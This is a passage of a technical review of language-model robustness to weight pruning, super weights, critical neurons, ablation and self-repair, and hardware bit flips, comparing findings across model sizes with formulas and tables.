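The 13-billion-parameter Llama outperforms the 7-billion one with up to 95% of weights deleted but does worse at 99%, even though it has almost twice as many weights left. It may have needed more training. With 67 million training tokens from a different text collection, the 7-billion model's perplexity at 95% was 24.34, worse than the 13.48 in the main experiment.

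These results show how well a model can recover through retraining, rather than how well it tolerates deletion. Without retraining, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5,619 after SparseGPT removed 95% of its weights. Jang and colleagues note that their pruned models only narrowly outperform ordinary small models with a similar number of weights, so the original model's size may give the pruned version only a modest advantage.

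Here too, perplexity does not reflect all of the damage. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the easier set of ARC science questions was 76% with 70% of its weights deleted, 51% with 95% deleted and 42% with 99% deleted. Performance on grade-school word problems and open-ended factual questions also fell, especially when the most weights were deleted.

### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight could raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to chance. They call such weights super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues identified.

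| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy on easy ARC questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 | too large to compute | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | too large to compute | 80.8% → 25.1% |

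Perplexity rose 3,663-fold in OLMo-1B and about 4,400-fold in OLMo-7B, so the larger model was no more robust by this measure, but it kept much more of its accuracy. Choosing the most probable of four answers is easier than predicting ordinary text, and a badly damaged model can sometimes still do it.

Deleting a super weight does so much damage because super weights produce massive activations, the few huge values in the residual stream that also protected Pythia models against attacks. The massive activations tied to super weights are also called super activations. A super weight sits in the second matrix of a feed-forward block, which writes the block's result to the residual stream. When its input neuron is strongly active, the product of the weight and the neuron's activation adds a huge value to one dimension of the stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the value persists.

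In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that massive activations can be 100,000 times larger than others and stay nearly constant whatever the input. They act like a constant that later layers rely on, and they make attention heads focus on the tokens that carry them. Deleting the super weight removes this constant for every text. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weight positions that produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 of their text samples.

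As in the example with four weights, the product of a weight and its input matters more than the weight alone, so magnitude is not enough to identify a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the two largest weights in each model's second feed-forward matrices in five other models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and found essentially no effect. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B were even larger than those in OLMo-1B (about 1.20 against 0.83), but deleting them did no harm.

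Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse is not universal. But they did not search these five models for weights that cause activation spikes, so the models may have super weights elsewhere.

### Critical neurons in models of up to 72 billion parameters

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for neurons that a model cannot function without. They use "neuron" broadly, to mean individual outputs in many parts of a network. They added noise to the input embeddings 100 times and ranked all neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they switched off the top-ranked neurons one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

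In Qwen2.5-72B, switching off three of about 1.1 billion neurons raised perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400 and reduced the scores on seven benchmarks to zero. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a 72-billion-parameter model, but in the results that figure is for Gemma-7B.) Most critical neurons were outputs of the same feed-forward matrices that contain the super weights, so both findings may largely concern the same mechanism. Qin and colleagues also found critical neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models in which deleting the largest weights had no effect.

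The number of critical neurons showed no clear trend with model size. In Qwen2.5, the count was 3 at 0.5 billion parameters, 10 at 7 billion, 45 at 32 billion and 3 at 72 billion. These counts are upper limits, because the search adds neurons in a fixed order and may include some that contribute little.

Unlike deleting super weights, switching off critical neurons did most of its damage only when all of them were off. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off all four raised perplexity from 17.9 to about 1.6 million, but switching off any three raised it to at most 24.9. The same was true of the 3-billion-parameter version, where switching off any three raised perplexity to at most 30.2. Qin and colleagues tested every combination only in these two models, so critical neurons may behave differently in others.

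### Why most deletions miss the critical weights

A model can tolerate the loss of most weights and still depend on a few, because an ordinary deletion is unlikely to hit those few. Suppose that k of a model's N weights are critical, and an experimenter deletes a random fraction f of all the weights. Each critical weight survives with probability 1 − f. If N is large, all k survive with probability

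(1 − f)^k.

If the damage instead occurs only when the whole group is deleted, as with the critical neurons in the two small Llama models, the probability of deleting all k is f^k. The table uses the two super weights of OLMo-1B, the six of Phi-3-mini and a group of four neurons.

| Share deleted at random | Misses both super weights (k = 2) | Misses all six super weights (k = 6) | Hits all four neurons in a group |
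|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1% | 98.0% | 94.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 81.0% | 53.1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 25.0% | 1.6% | 1 in 16 |

Deleting 1% of OLMo-1B's weights at random removes about 13 million weights but leaves both super weights in place 98% of the time. Even then, the model may still not work, because the effects of losing many ordinary weights also add up.

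The formula does not include N, so if k stays roughly the same as models grow, losing the same fraction of weights is about as risky for a larger model as for a smaller one, while losing the same number is less risky. For example, deleting a million random weights has about a 0.16% chance of hitting a super weight in OLMo-1B, but only a 0.03% chance in OLMo-7B. The same reasoning applies to random memory faults, although a flipped bit changes a weight without necessarily deleting it.

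Random tests can therefore easily miss critical components. As a comparison for their method, Qin and colleagues switched off up to 1,000 random neurons in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, and perplexity rose only gradually. A random sample of 1,000 from 1.1 billion neurons has about a 3 in a million chance of including any of the three critical ones.

Pruning methods do better than random deletion because they select which weights to keep. The known super weights are unusually large for their matrices, so magnitude pruning keeps them even when it deletes half or more of the weights. Wanda also takes the size of each weight's inputs into account, which protects super weights further because their inputs are large too. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) examined the weights that the compression method HASSLE-free treats as critical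 in Llama-2-7B. Their columns closely matched those of the super weight and other outliers, although the method does not search for super weights.

Removing larger structures is riskier because a super weight can be deleted along with the rest of its unit. This might explain why some layers were so sensitive to losing whole structures in tests by Gao and colleagues, who did not check for super weights. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many feed-forward blocks, have a similar weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these blocks are pivotal to the model's output, so a method that removes whole blocks must keep them.

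## Switching off heads and layers, and what ablation then measures

When ablating part of a model barely changes the output, researchers usually infer that the part did little. This inference often fails because other parts of the model can compensate for the loss. In the most detailed comparison so far, larger models compensated for less of the damage than smaller ones, although one might expect the opposite.

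### Three kinds of ablation

To switch off a head or layer, an experimenter has to replace the vector that it adds to the residual stream:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts.
- Resample ablation uses the output that the component computed on some other text, drawn at random.

The choice of replacement value matters because an output often has a constant part and a part that depends on the text. Suppose a head writes 6 into one dimension of the stream if a name appeared earlier and 4 if not, and the two cases are equally common. Mean ablation writes 5, which removes only the information about the name. Zero ablation also removes the constant 5, which later layers may depend on as they do on massive activations. Resample ablation writes 4 or 6, both values that later layers normally receive, but the result varies from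 draw to draw, so researchers average over several draws.

### Direct and total effects

The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to produce the logits. Because the stream is a sum, each component's own share of the correct token's logit can be read off from its output. This share is its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets all later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

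self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 2.0 logits to the right answer, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.6, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4 logits. Ranking heads by ablation alone would put this one below a head that adds only 0.8 logits but gets no repair.

Ablating one head at a time can entirely miss the contribution of interchangeable heads. For example, if head A adds 2.0 logits, and head B adds the same amount only when A does not, ablating either head alone leaves their combined contribution at 2.0 logits.

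| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 0 | – |
| A | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Tested one at a time, both heads look useless. Only the joint ablation reveals that the model needs one of them.

Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed all three, and the logit margin of the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as ablating them separately did in total.

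### Where the repair comes from

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which had been lowering the leading answer's logit, now lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits, the same proportion as in the example of 2.0 and 0.6.

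This model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout teaches models to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favor models with backup components, but they have not tested this.

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda ablated single attention heads, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in the later layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. The repair was partial on average but varied greatly, even for the same head. It could be almost absent on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

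Some of the repair needs no response from any other head or neuron. Just before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. This step is the final LayerNorm (or a close variant of it). Removing a helpful head tends to shorten the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains is scaled up. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but this step,

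change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 2.0 and S/S′ is 1.05, the logit changes by 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5. Rescaling alone therefore repairs 0.5 logits, a quarter of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, in many layers, rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The figure is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head contributed most, and because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. In some places they describe it instead as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

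The other mechanism they identify is anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last feed-forward block, made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensate on different prompts, and many others make small changes that partly cancel. As a result, small changes in the set-up could have considerably altered any estimate of anti-erasure's overall share, so Rushing and Nanda don't give one.

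### Zero ablation can overshoot

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was already there. They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer, and one or two neurons per model carried slightly more than half of the verdict. If such a neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to v delivers a dose of

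λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

A dose (λ) of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about whether the statement is true, and −1 gives it the value for the opposite answer. With a = 3 and a′ = 1, zero ablation gives λ = −2, which reverses that information at twice its normal strength instead of removing it. With a = 3.0 and a′ = 2.8, zero ablation gives λ = −29. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can also be far from 0 on pairs where a and a′ are nearly equal.

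Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose in steps and measured how other parts of the network responded. For doses between −1 and 1, the response was close to a straight line. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions they examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the main neurons. The straight lines suggest that these parts respond to the main neurons all the time and that ablation only makes this visible, since the response of a backup that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then rise.

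They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda estimated, so its share depends on the task and the kind of intervention. They also found linear responses in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small. They did not compare model sizes within a family.

### Larger models repaired less of the same damage

McGrath and colleagues tested only one model. Rushing and Nanda tested several but report no trend with size. Together, the two studies show that self-repair occurs in both small and fairly large models, but they don't show whether it grows or shrinks with size.

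Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested directly for a trend across six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the same name task as Gong and colleagues. Because ten heads can contribute far more in one model than in another, they zeroed the most important name-copying heads until they had removed a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits in every model. They then split the repair into three parts: suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, could lower it less; all other heads and feed-forward blocks could contribute more; and the final LayerNorm could rescale the result.

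| Parameters | Logits removed | Repair from weaker suppression | Repair from other components | Repair from rescaling | Margin lost | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
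| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models repaired slightly more than all of the damage, while the three larger ones repaired less than half. In a separate test at 0.5 logits, the 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about a quarter. Most of the decline occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The repair mechanism also varied among the smaller models. The 410-million-parameter model relied mostly on weaker suppression, while in the 1-billion-parameter model a single head supplied most of the backup.

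Larger models still had backups. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their normal output, the margin fell further at every model size, by 0.30 logits in the largest. The backup in that model was spread over 34 heads, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of the responses may cancel one another.

The pattern also appeared in OPT models and under a different kind of damage, rounding selected heads to 4 bits. After rounding, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% in the OPT model with 125 million parameters to 98% in the one with 6.7 billion.

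Gupta and colleagues conclude that compression that does almost no damage to a small model can substantially damage a large one. This goes further than their data, because they set the amount of damage in advance and so cannot show whether larger models suffer less of it. Some models were also hard to damage at all. Rounding 40 heads of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, or 170 heads of the 2.8-billion one, did not remove even 0.5 logits. These results are compatible with the evidence that rounding a whole model usually hurts larger models less. A loss of 0.58 logits also leaves most of the largest model's original margin of 4.32, so the right name would usually still score highest.

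The cause may not be size itself, since the smallest Pythia model was trained on about 29 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest. The experiment also covers only one task, with prompts built from templates.

If larger models repair less, the drop after ablating a component is closer to that component's direct contribution. But larger models may also spread the same job over more heads. Gupta and colleagues identified 98 name-copying heads in the smallest model and 389 in the largest. When hundreds of heads share a task, ablating any one of them can have a small effect even without repair.

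*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies heads in vision-language models that favour an answer from prior knowledge over what the image shows. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL, ablating a group of 21 such heads changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases ablating any one of them alone did not. In the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The two models have different architectures, so the difference between them is not evidence about size.

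### Deleting and swapping whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed entire layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, one at a time, and also swapped neighbouring layers. Most of these changes left 72 to 95% of the models' top predictions the same. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that the order of some neighbouring layers matters little.

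Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, ruined every model's predictions. Lad and colleagues think this layer works more like an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors than like an ordinary layer. Swapping the last two layers was just as harmful in Pythia but not in GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

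Models with more layers were more robust to losing one, partly because a single layer is a smaller fraction of the total. One layer is a twelfth of the layers in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and a forty-eighth of those in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Removing one layer from GPT-2 small is therefore proportionally equivalent to removing four from GPT-2 XL.

Lad and colleagues' conclusion is about the number of layers, not the number of parameters at a fixed depth. Pythia would allow a cleaner test of parameter count, because its 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have 24 layers, and its 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models both have 32. Lad and colleagues also can't say why GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. It may be because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, or because it has fewer parameters per layer, so deleting a layer removes less.

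### The layer that matters may be the wrong one to repair

An intervention that finds an important layer doesn't necessarily show where to fix a fault. Labiosa and colleagues tested this in their study of errors in the input text. For each layer, they measured three things:

- how far the errors moved the layer's activations
- how often putting back the undisturbed activations at that layer rescued a failed answer
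- how much accuracy improved after they trained a small adapter (an addition to the weights) at and around that layer

The three measures peaked in different layers. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring activations worked best in roughly the first eight layers after the initial one. Restoring tended to help least in the layers that moved most, with correlations between −0.72 and −0.88. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each model provides the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

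Adapters did the most harm in early and middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter around layers 8 to 11 lowered accuracy on maths problems with errors in them by 7.8 percentage points, while one in the last four layers raised it by 0.3. Labiosa and colleagues' explanation is that restoration puts back exactly the right activations for one input, whereas an adapter changes how the layer processes every input, including those the model already handled well. This also changes the input to all the later layers.

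The disturbance built up more in the late layers of larger Qwen2.5 models. But in the 14-billion-parameter model, restoring activations in the first third of the layers rescued 73% of failed answers, compared with only 42% in the last third. Measuring where activations change most would therefore not identify the layers where restoring them helps most in this model.

Whether the mismatch grows with model size is unclear. In the 7-billion-parameter model, even restoring every layer rescued only 67% of failed answers, below the 80% that Labiosa and colleagues required for a reliable test. In the 14-billion-parameter model, random activations rescued 20.5% of failed answers, so part of the effect there may not come from the restored information.

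### Joint ablation and restoration in larger models

Ablating heads together is the obvious way to find hidden backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs. A model with 2,560 heads has about 3.3 million pairs and 2.8 billion groups of three.

Gong and colleagues avoid most of this work by starting from a set of heads that a researcher already thinks is important. They measure the effect of ablating every other head twice, once with that set intact and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the example with two interchangeable heads, ablating B causes no drop while A is present and a 2.0-logit drop once A is removed, so B ranks high. Ablating a head that does nothing has no effect either time. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of heads instead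 of the number of combinations.

In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. It worked this well only when the right three heads were removed. Removing other sets of three that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, slightly worse than chance.

The evidence from other tasks and models is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method chose better heads than random selection in all eight models from other families, but it beat a simple list of the next most likely candidates in only five.

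Putting components back can reveal backups too. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues compare two procedures. One starts from a normal run and disrupts a component. The other starts from a disrupted run and restores one. What each can detect depends on how the components combine:

| How two components combine | Disrupt one in a normal run | Restore one in a disrupted run |
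|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | Output returns |
| Both are necessary | Output lost | No change |
| Their effects add up | Part of the output lost | Part of the output returns |

Disrupting one component at a time misses pairs in which either component is enough to produce the behaviour, and restoring one at a time misses pairs in which both are needed, so a researcher needs both tests. Most methods for finding the components behind a behaviour rely on disruption, so they are likely to leave out backups.

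Better baselines help at any model size. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation where possible, or holding the LayerNorm scale at its normal value during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed in this way, their success rate at ranking backups rose from 94% to 98%. Researchers comparing models of different sizes should also match the amount of damage, as Gupta and colleagues did, not only the number of heads.

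Direct effects are a useful check on ablation because self-repair can't mask them, but they can't replace ablation. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had almost no direct effect on the answer but large total effects, because later layers used the early layers' outputs.

### When a small or large drop is informative

Ablation can still be useful when a model repairs itself. Rushing and Nanda point out that a researcher looking for the components behind a behaviour often needs only to separate the important ones from the rest, and a few components usually matter far more than the others. If two heads directly add 2.0 and 0.1 logits and the model repairs 70% of each loss, the measured drops are 0.6 and 0.03, which are too small but in the right order. Ranking mistakes become likely when the contributions are similar or when the model repairs one loss much more completely than another.

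Ablation can also correct mistakes made by other methods. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), some heads whose attention patterns look clear and meaningful were dispensable, while some with patterns that are hard to interpret were critical. In one six-layer model with 48 heads, removing any one of 17 heads reduced performance substantially, and removing any one of another 13 reduced it moderately.

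The total effect of removing a head, including any repair by the rest of the model, is the right measure of whether the model still works without it. But a small drop in performance doesn't show what the head normally does, because the head could be idle, later layers could have compensated, or another head could do the same job. A large drop is stronger evidence that the model relies on the head, provided that later layers could plausibly have received the replacement output in normal use.

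## Bit flips from hardware faults

Radiation, low voltage or ageing chips occasionally flip one of the bits that store a model's weights and activations. These faults aren't targeted at any part of the model, and they often go unnoticed. When researchers flip the same number of bits in models of different sizes, the larger models usually do about as well as the smaller ones, or somewhat better. A larger model can do much worse when the same fraction of bits is flipped. In one such comparison in the Qwen2.5 family, the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed 17 times as often as the 0.5-billion-parameter one.

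### One flipped bit in a 16-bit number

Many language models use bfloat16, a format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. It represents the number

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128),

where s is the sign bit, and e and m are the exponent and mantissa bits, each read as a whole number. A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0. The table shows what it becomes when one bit flips.

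| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.504 |

Most of these changes resemble noise or pruning. The exception is flipping the highest exponent bit. This bit is 0 in every weight between −1 and 1, so flipping it adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

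Other formats limit the damage. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. In an 8-bit integer format, a single flip moves a weight by at most 128 of the 256 levels. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* that Qwen2.5-7B withstood flips better in float16 than in bfloat16, and that versions with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits kept nearly all their accuracy.

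### Faults in memory and faults in computation

A memory fault changes a stored weight, which stays wrong until someone reloads the model. A computation fault changes an intermediate value once, during a particular step.

Sun and colleagues traced one bit flip in a weight and one in an activation. The flipped weight distorted one dimension of a layer's output at every token position, and the next layer spread the error to all the other dimensions. The flipped activation at first affected only one token position, and a normalization step shrank the error before attention could carry it to other positions.

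The researchers injected more than 13 million faults, one per run, at random places in the models' weight matrices or their outputs. The memory of modern GPUs, the chips that run most language models, can correct a single flipped bit but not two together, so they imitated memory faults by flipping two bits of the same weight. On average, faults lowered the models' scores by 2.28% from their normal level. The largest drop was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults on the GSM8K word problems.

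Flips in the highest exponent bit probably caused most of the harm from memory faults. On GSM8K, memory faults turned 13.28% of outputs into repeated or meaningless text, compared with about 1% for computation faults. Two random flips in a 16-bit number include the highest exponent bit 12.5% of the time. This is close to 13.28%, so most memory faults that hit this bit may have produced such text. Flips in the mantissa alone never produced it.

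### Model size when a few bits flip

Sun and colleagues compared five Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice tests. All five lost similar amounts of accuracy, and the researchers concluded that size does not affect resilience within a family. They also write that larger models become increasingly vulnerable to memory faults, but this comparison does not show that.

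They suggest that the five models behave alike because they share an architecture and probably similar training. The number format may also contribute. A random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit in a model of any size. Such a flip can raise a weight to nearly 10³⁸, which would probably corrupt the output of any of these models.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in the values that individual GPU instructions handle, so a fault could corrupt a memory address as well as a weight or activation. They tested two sizes each of GPT-2 (124 and 774 million parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 1.7 billion). A single flip caused a crash or a wrong output in roughly 15 to 30% of runs, and eight flips did so in over 75%. More than 90% of the crashes came from illegal memory accesses.

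In all three families, more of the faults had no visible effect on the larger model, but results on particular tasks were mixed. When predicting the last word of a passage, the larger Llama was more robust than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models were less robust. On GSM8K, the larger model did worse in every family. But Chai and colleagues used only one question or passage per task, so these differences may be due more to the question or passage chosen than to the model.

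They also measured how often an error inside a model corrupted its output. This happened 44% less often in the larger GPT-2 and 46% less often in the larger Qwen3, but 15% more often in the larger Llama. The most fragile layers also became more fragile with size. No layer of Llama-3.2-1B had an error rate above 10%, but the first layer of the 3-billion-parameter version had a rate close to 30%.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three models on thirteen tasks, injecting ten separate faults per question under each condition. The models have 3.8, 6.9 and 8.5 billion parameters but come from different families, so the results cannot separate the effect of size from that of model family.

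### Faults in short and long answers

Faults usually do more harm when a model writes out its answer. Sun and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.65% on multiple-choice tests and 3.2% on tasks with written answers. In a multiple-choice test, the right option can still score highest despite a fault, but a wrong word in a written answer becomes part of the text the model continues from. GSM8K had the largest average loss, at 3.85%. Chai and colleagues found GSM8K to be one of the more robust tasks, but they again used a single problem.

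Huang and colleagues divided a run into three stages: reading the prompt, producing the first token and producing the rest. On multiple-choice tasks, computation faults at the first token did the most harm, because that token is usually the answer. They lowered average accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions from 83.7% to 79.5%, while memory faults at the same stage lowered it only to 83.1%. Faults after the first token had almost no effect on these tasks.

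Memory faults did more harm than computation faults on programming tasks. When a fault occurred while the model processed the prompt, average accuracy on the HumanEval test fell from 42.4% to 40.2% for computation faults and to 38.2% for memory faults. A wrong weight affects every later token, whereas a computation fault does no further harm if the model recovers from it. The effect of a fault also depended on when it occurred during the answer. In one word problem, faults at most of the tested steps had no effect, but faults at two steps lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

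### The same number of flips or the same error rate

The bit error rate is the fraction of stored bits that flip. If an experimenter flips the same number of bits in two models, the larger one gets a lower error rate. Suppose that 5,000 bits flip in each of two models with 16-bit weights:

| | 1.5 billion weights | 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | 24 billion | 1.12 trillion |
| Bit error rate after 5,000 flips | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
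| Flips needed for a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5,000 | 233,000 |

The error rate is about 47 times lower in the larger model, so that model could keep more of its accuracy without being more robust. Studies of deliberately chosen flips can have the same problem when they compare model sizes. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that smaller models are more susceptible, but they applied flips by number, in units of 500, rather than by rate.

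Comparing models at an equal fault rate per bit is usually more realistic than comparing them at an equal number of faults. Radiation and low voltage can flip any bit in memory, so a model that occupies more memory will have more flips. The Qwen2.5 comparison used one fault per run, which made the rate per bit 21 times lower in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 1.5-billion one. If each fault does equal harm in both models, that harm would occur about 21 times as often in the larger one on the same hardware. Both statements by Sun and colleagues could therefore be true, the first for a fixed number of faults and the second for a fixed rate.

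The same issue affects comparisons of dense and mixture-of-experts models. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, with a mixture-of-experts model from the same series that has 41.9 billion. Computation faults did similar harm in both. Memory faults did less harm in the mixture-of-experts model, which they attribute to faults landing in experts it wasn't using. On the ARC science questions, a memory fault during prompt reading lowered the mixture-of-experts model's accuracy by 0.66 points and the dense model's by 1.38. But at equal error rates, the larger model would receive 11 flips for every one in the smaller model, and if the losses added up, it would lose about 7 points.

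Sun and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama with an 18.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The mixture-of-experts model was more robust on translation and question answering but slightly less robust on multiple-choice tests, which appears to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a multiple-choice test processes the whole prompt at once, so some tokens almost always reach the damaged expert and the error spreads from there. In a longer answer, many later tokens are not routed to that expert. The two groups used different models and flipped different numbers of bits, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Chai and colleagues did not test any mixture-of-experts models.

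### Rare collapses in OPT-125M

Random bit flips can leave a model almost unharmed in most runs and ruin it in a few. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) rounded the weights of OPT-125M to 8 bits and flipped each bit in its main weight matrices with a probability of 0.0003, or roughly 200,000 flips per run. Across 500 runs with different random seeds, perplexity mostly stayed near normal, but it rose above 100 in 26 runs and reached 6,442 in the worst.

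They then narrowed down the list of flipped bits in some of the failed runs and replayed individual flips on an undamaged model. A single flip was enough to reproduce the collapse. In the cases they traced, the affected weights all multiplied the same activation, whose values reached about 6 while neighbouring activations mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. An error in one of these weights therefore did about 30 times as much immediate damage as the same error in a weight that multiplied a neighbouring activation. As with super weights, the damage depended on the input as well as the weight.

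A remedy that Liu and Chen tested supports this explanation. They rotated the activations so that no single activation was as large, and adjusted the weights to match. This prevented every collapse in 1,000 runs on each of four other models.

If a model has k critical bits, each of which can ruin it alone, and any given bit flips with probability p, then the chance that a run flips none of the critical bits is (1 − p)^k, as with random deletions. With p = 0.0003 and 5.2% of runs failing, k is about 180, out of some 680 million stored bits. This estimate assumes that each failure came from a single flipped bit, which Liu and Chen checked only in representative cases.

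Average resilience is the wrong statistic for a safety claim about such a model, because an average loss of 2% could mean that every run is slightly worse or that one run in fifty is useless. The second case may be far more dangerous. A memory fault would also keep affecting every user until someone reloaded the weights. Sun and colleagues restored the flipped bits after each run, as a controlled experiment requires, so their averages do not include this continuing damage.

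### Larger models at equal error rates

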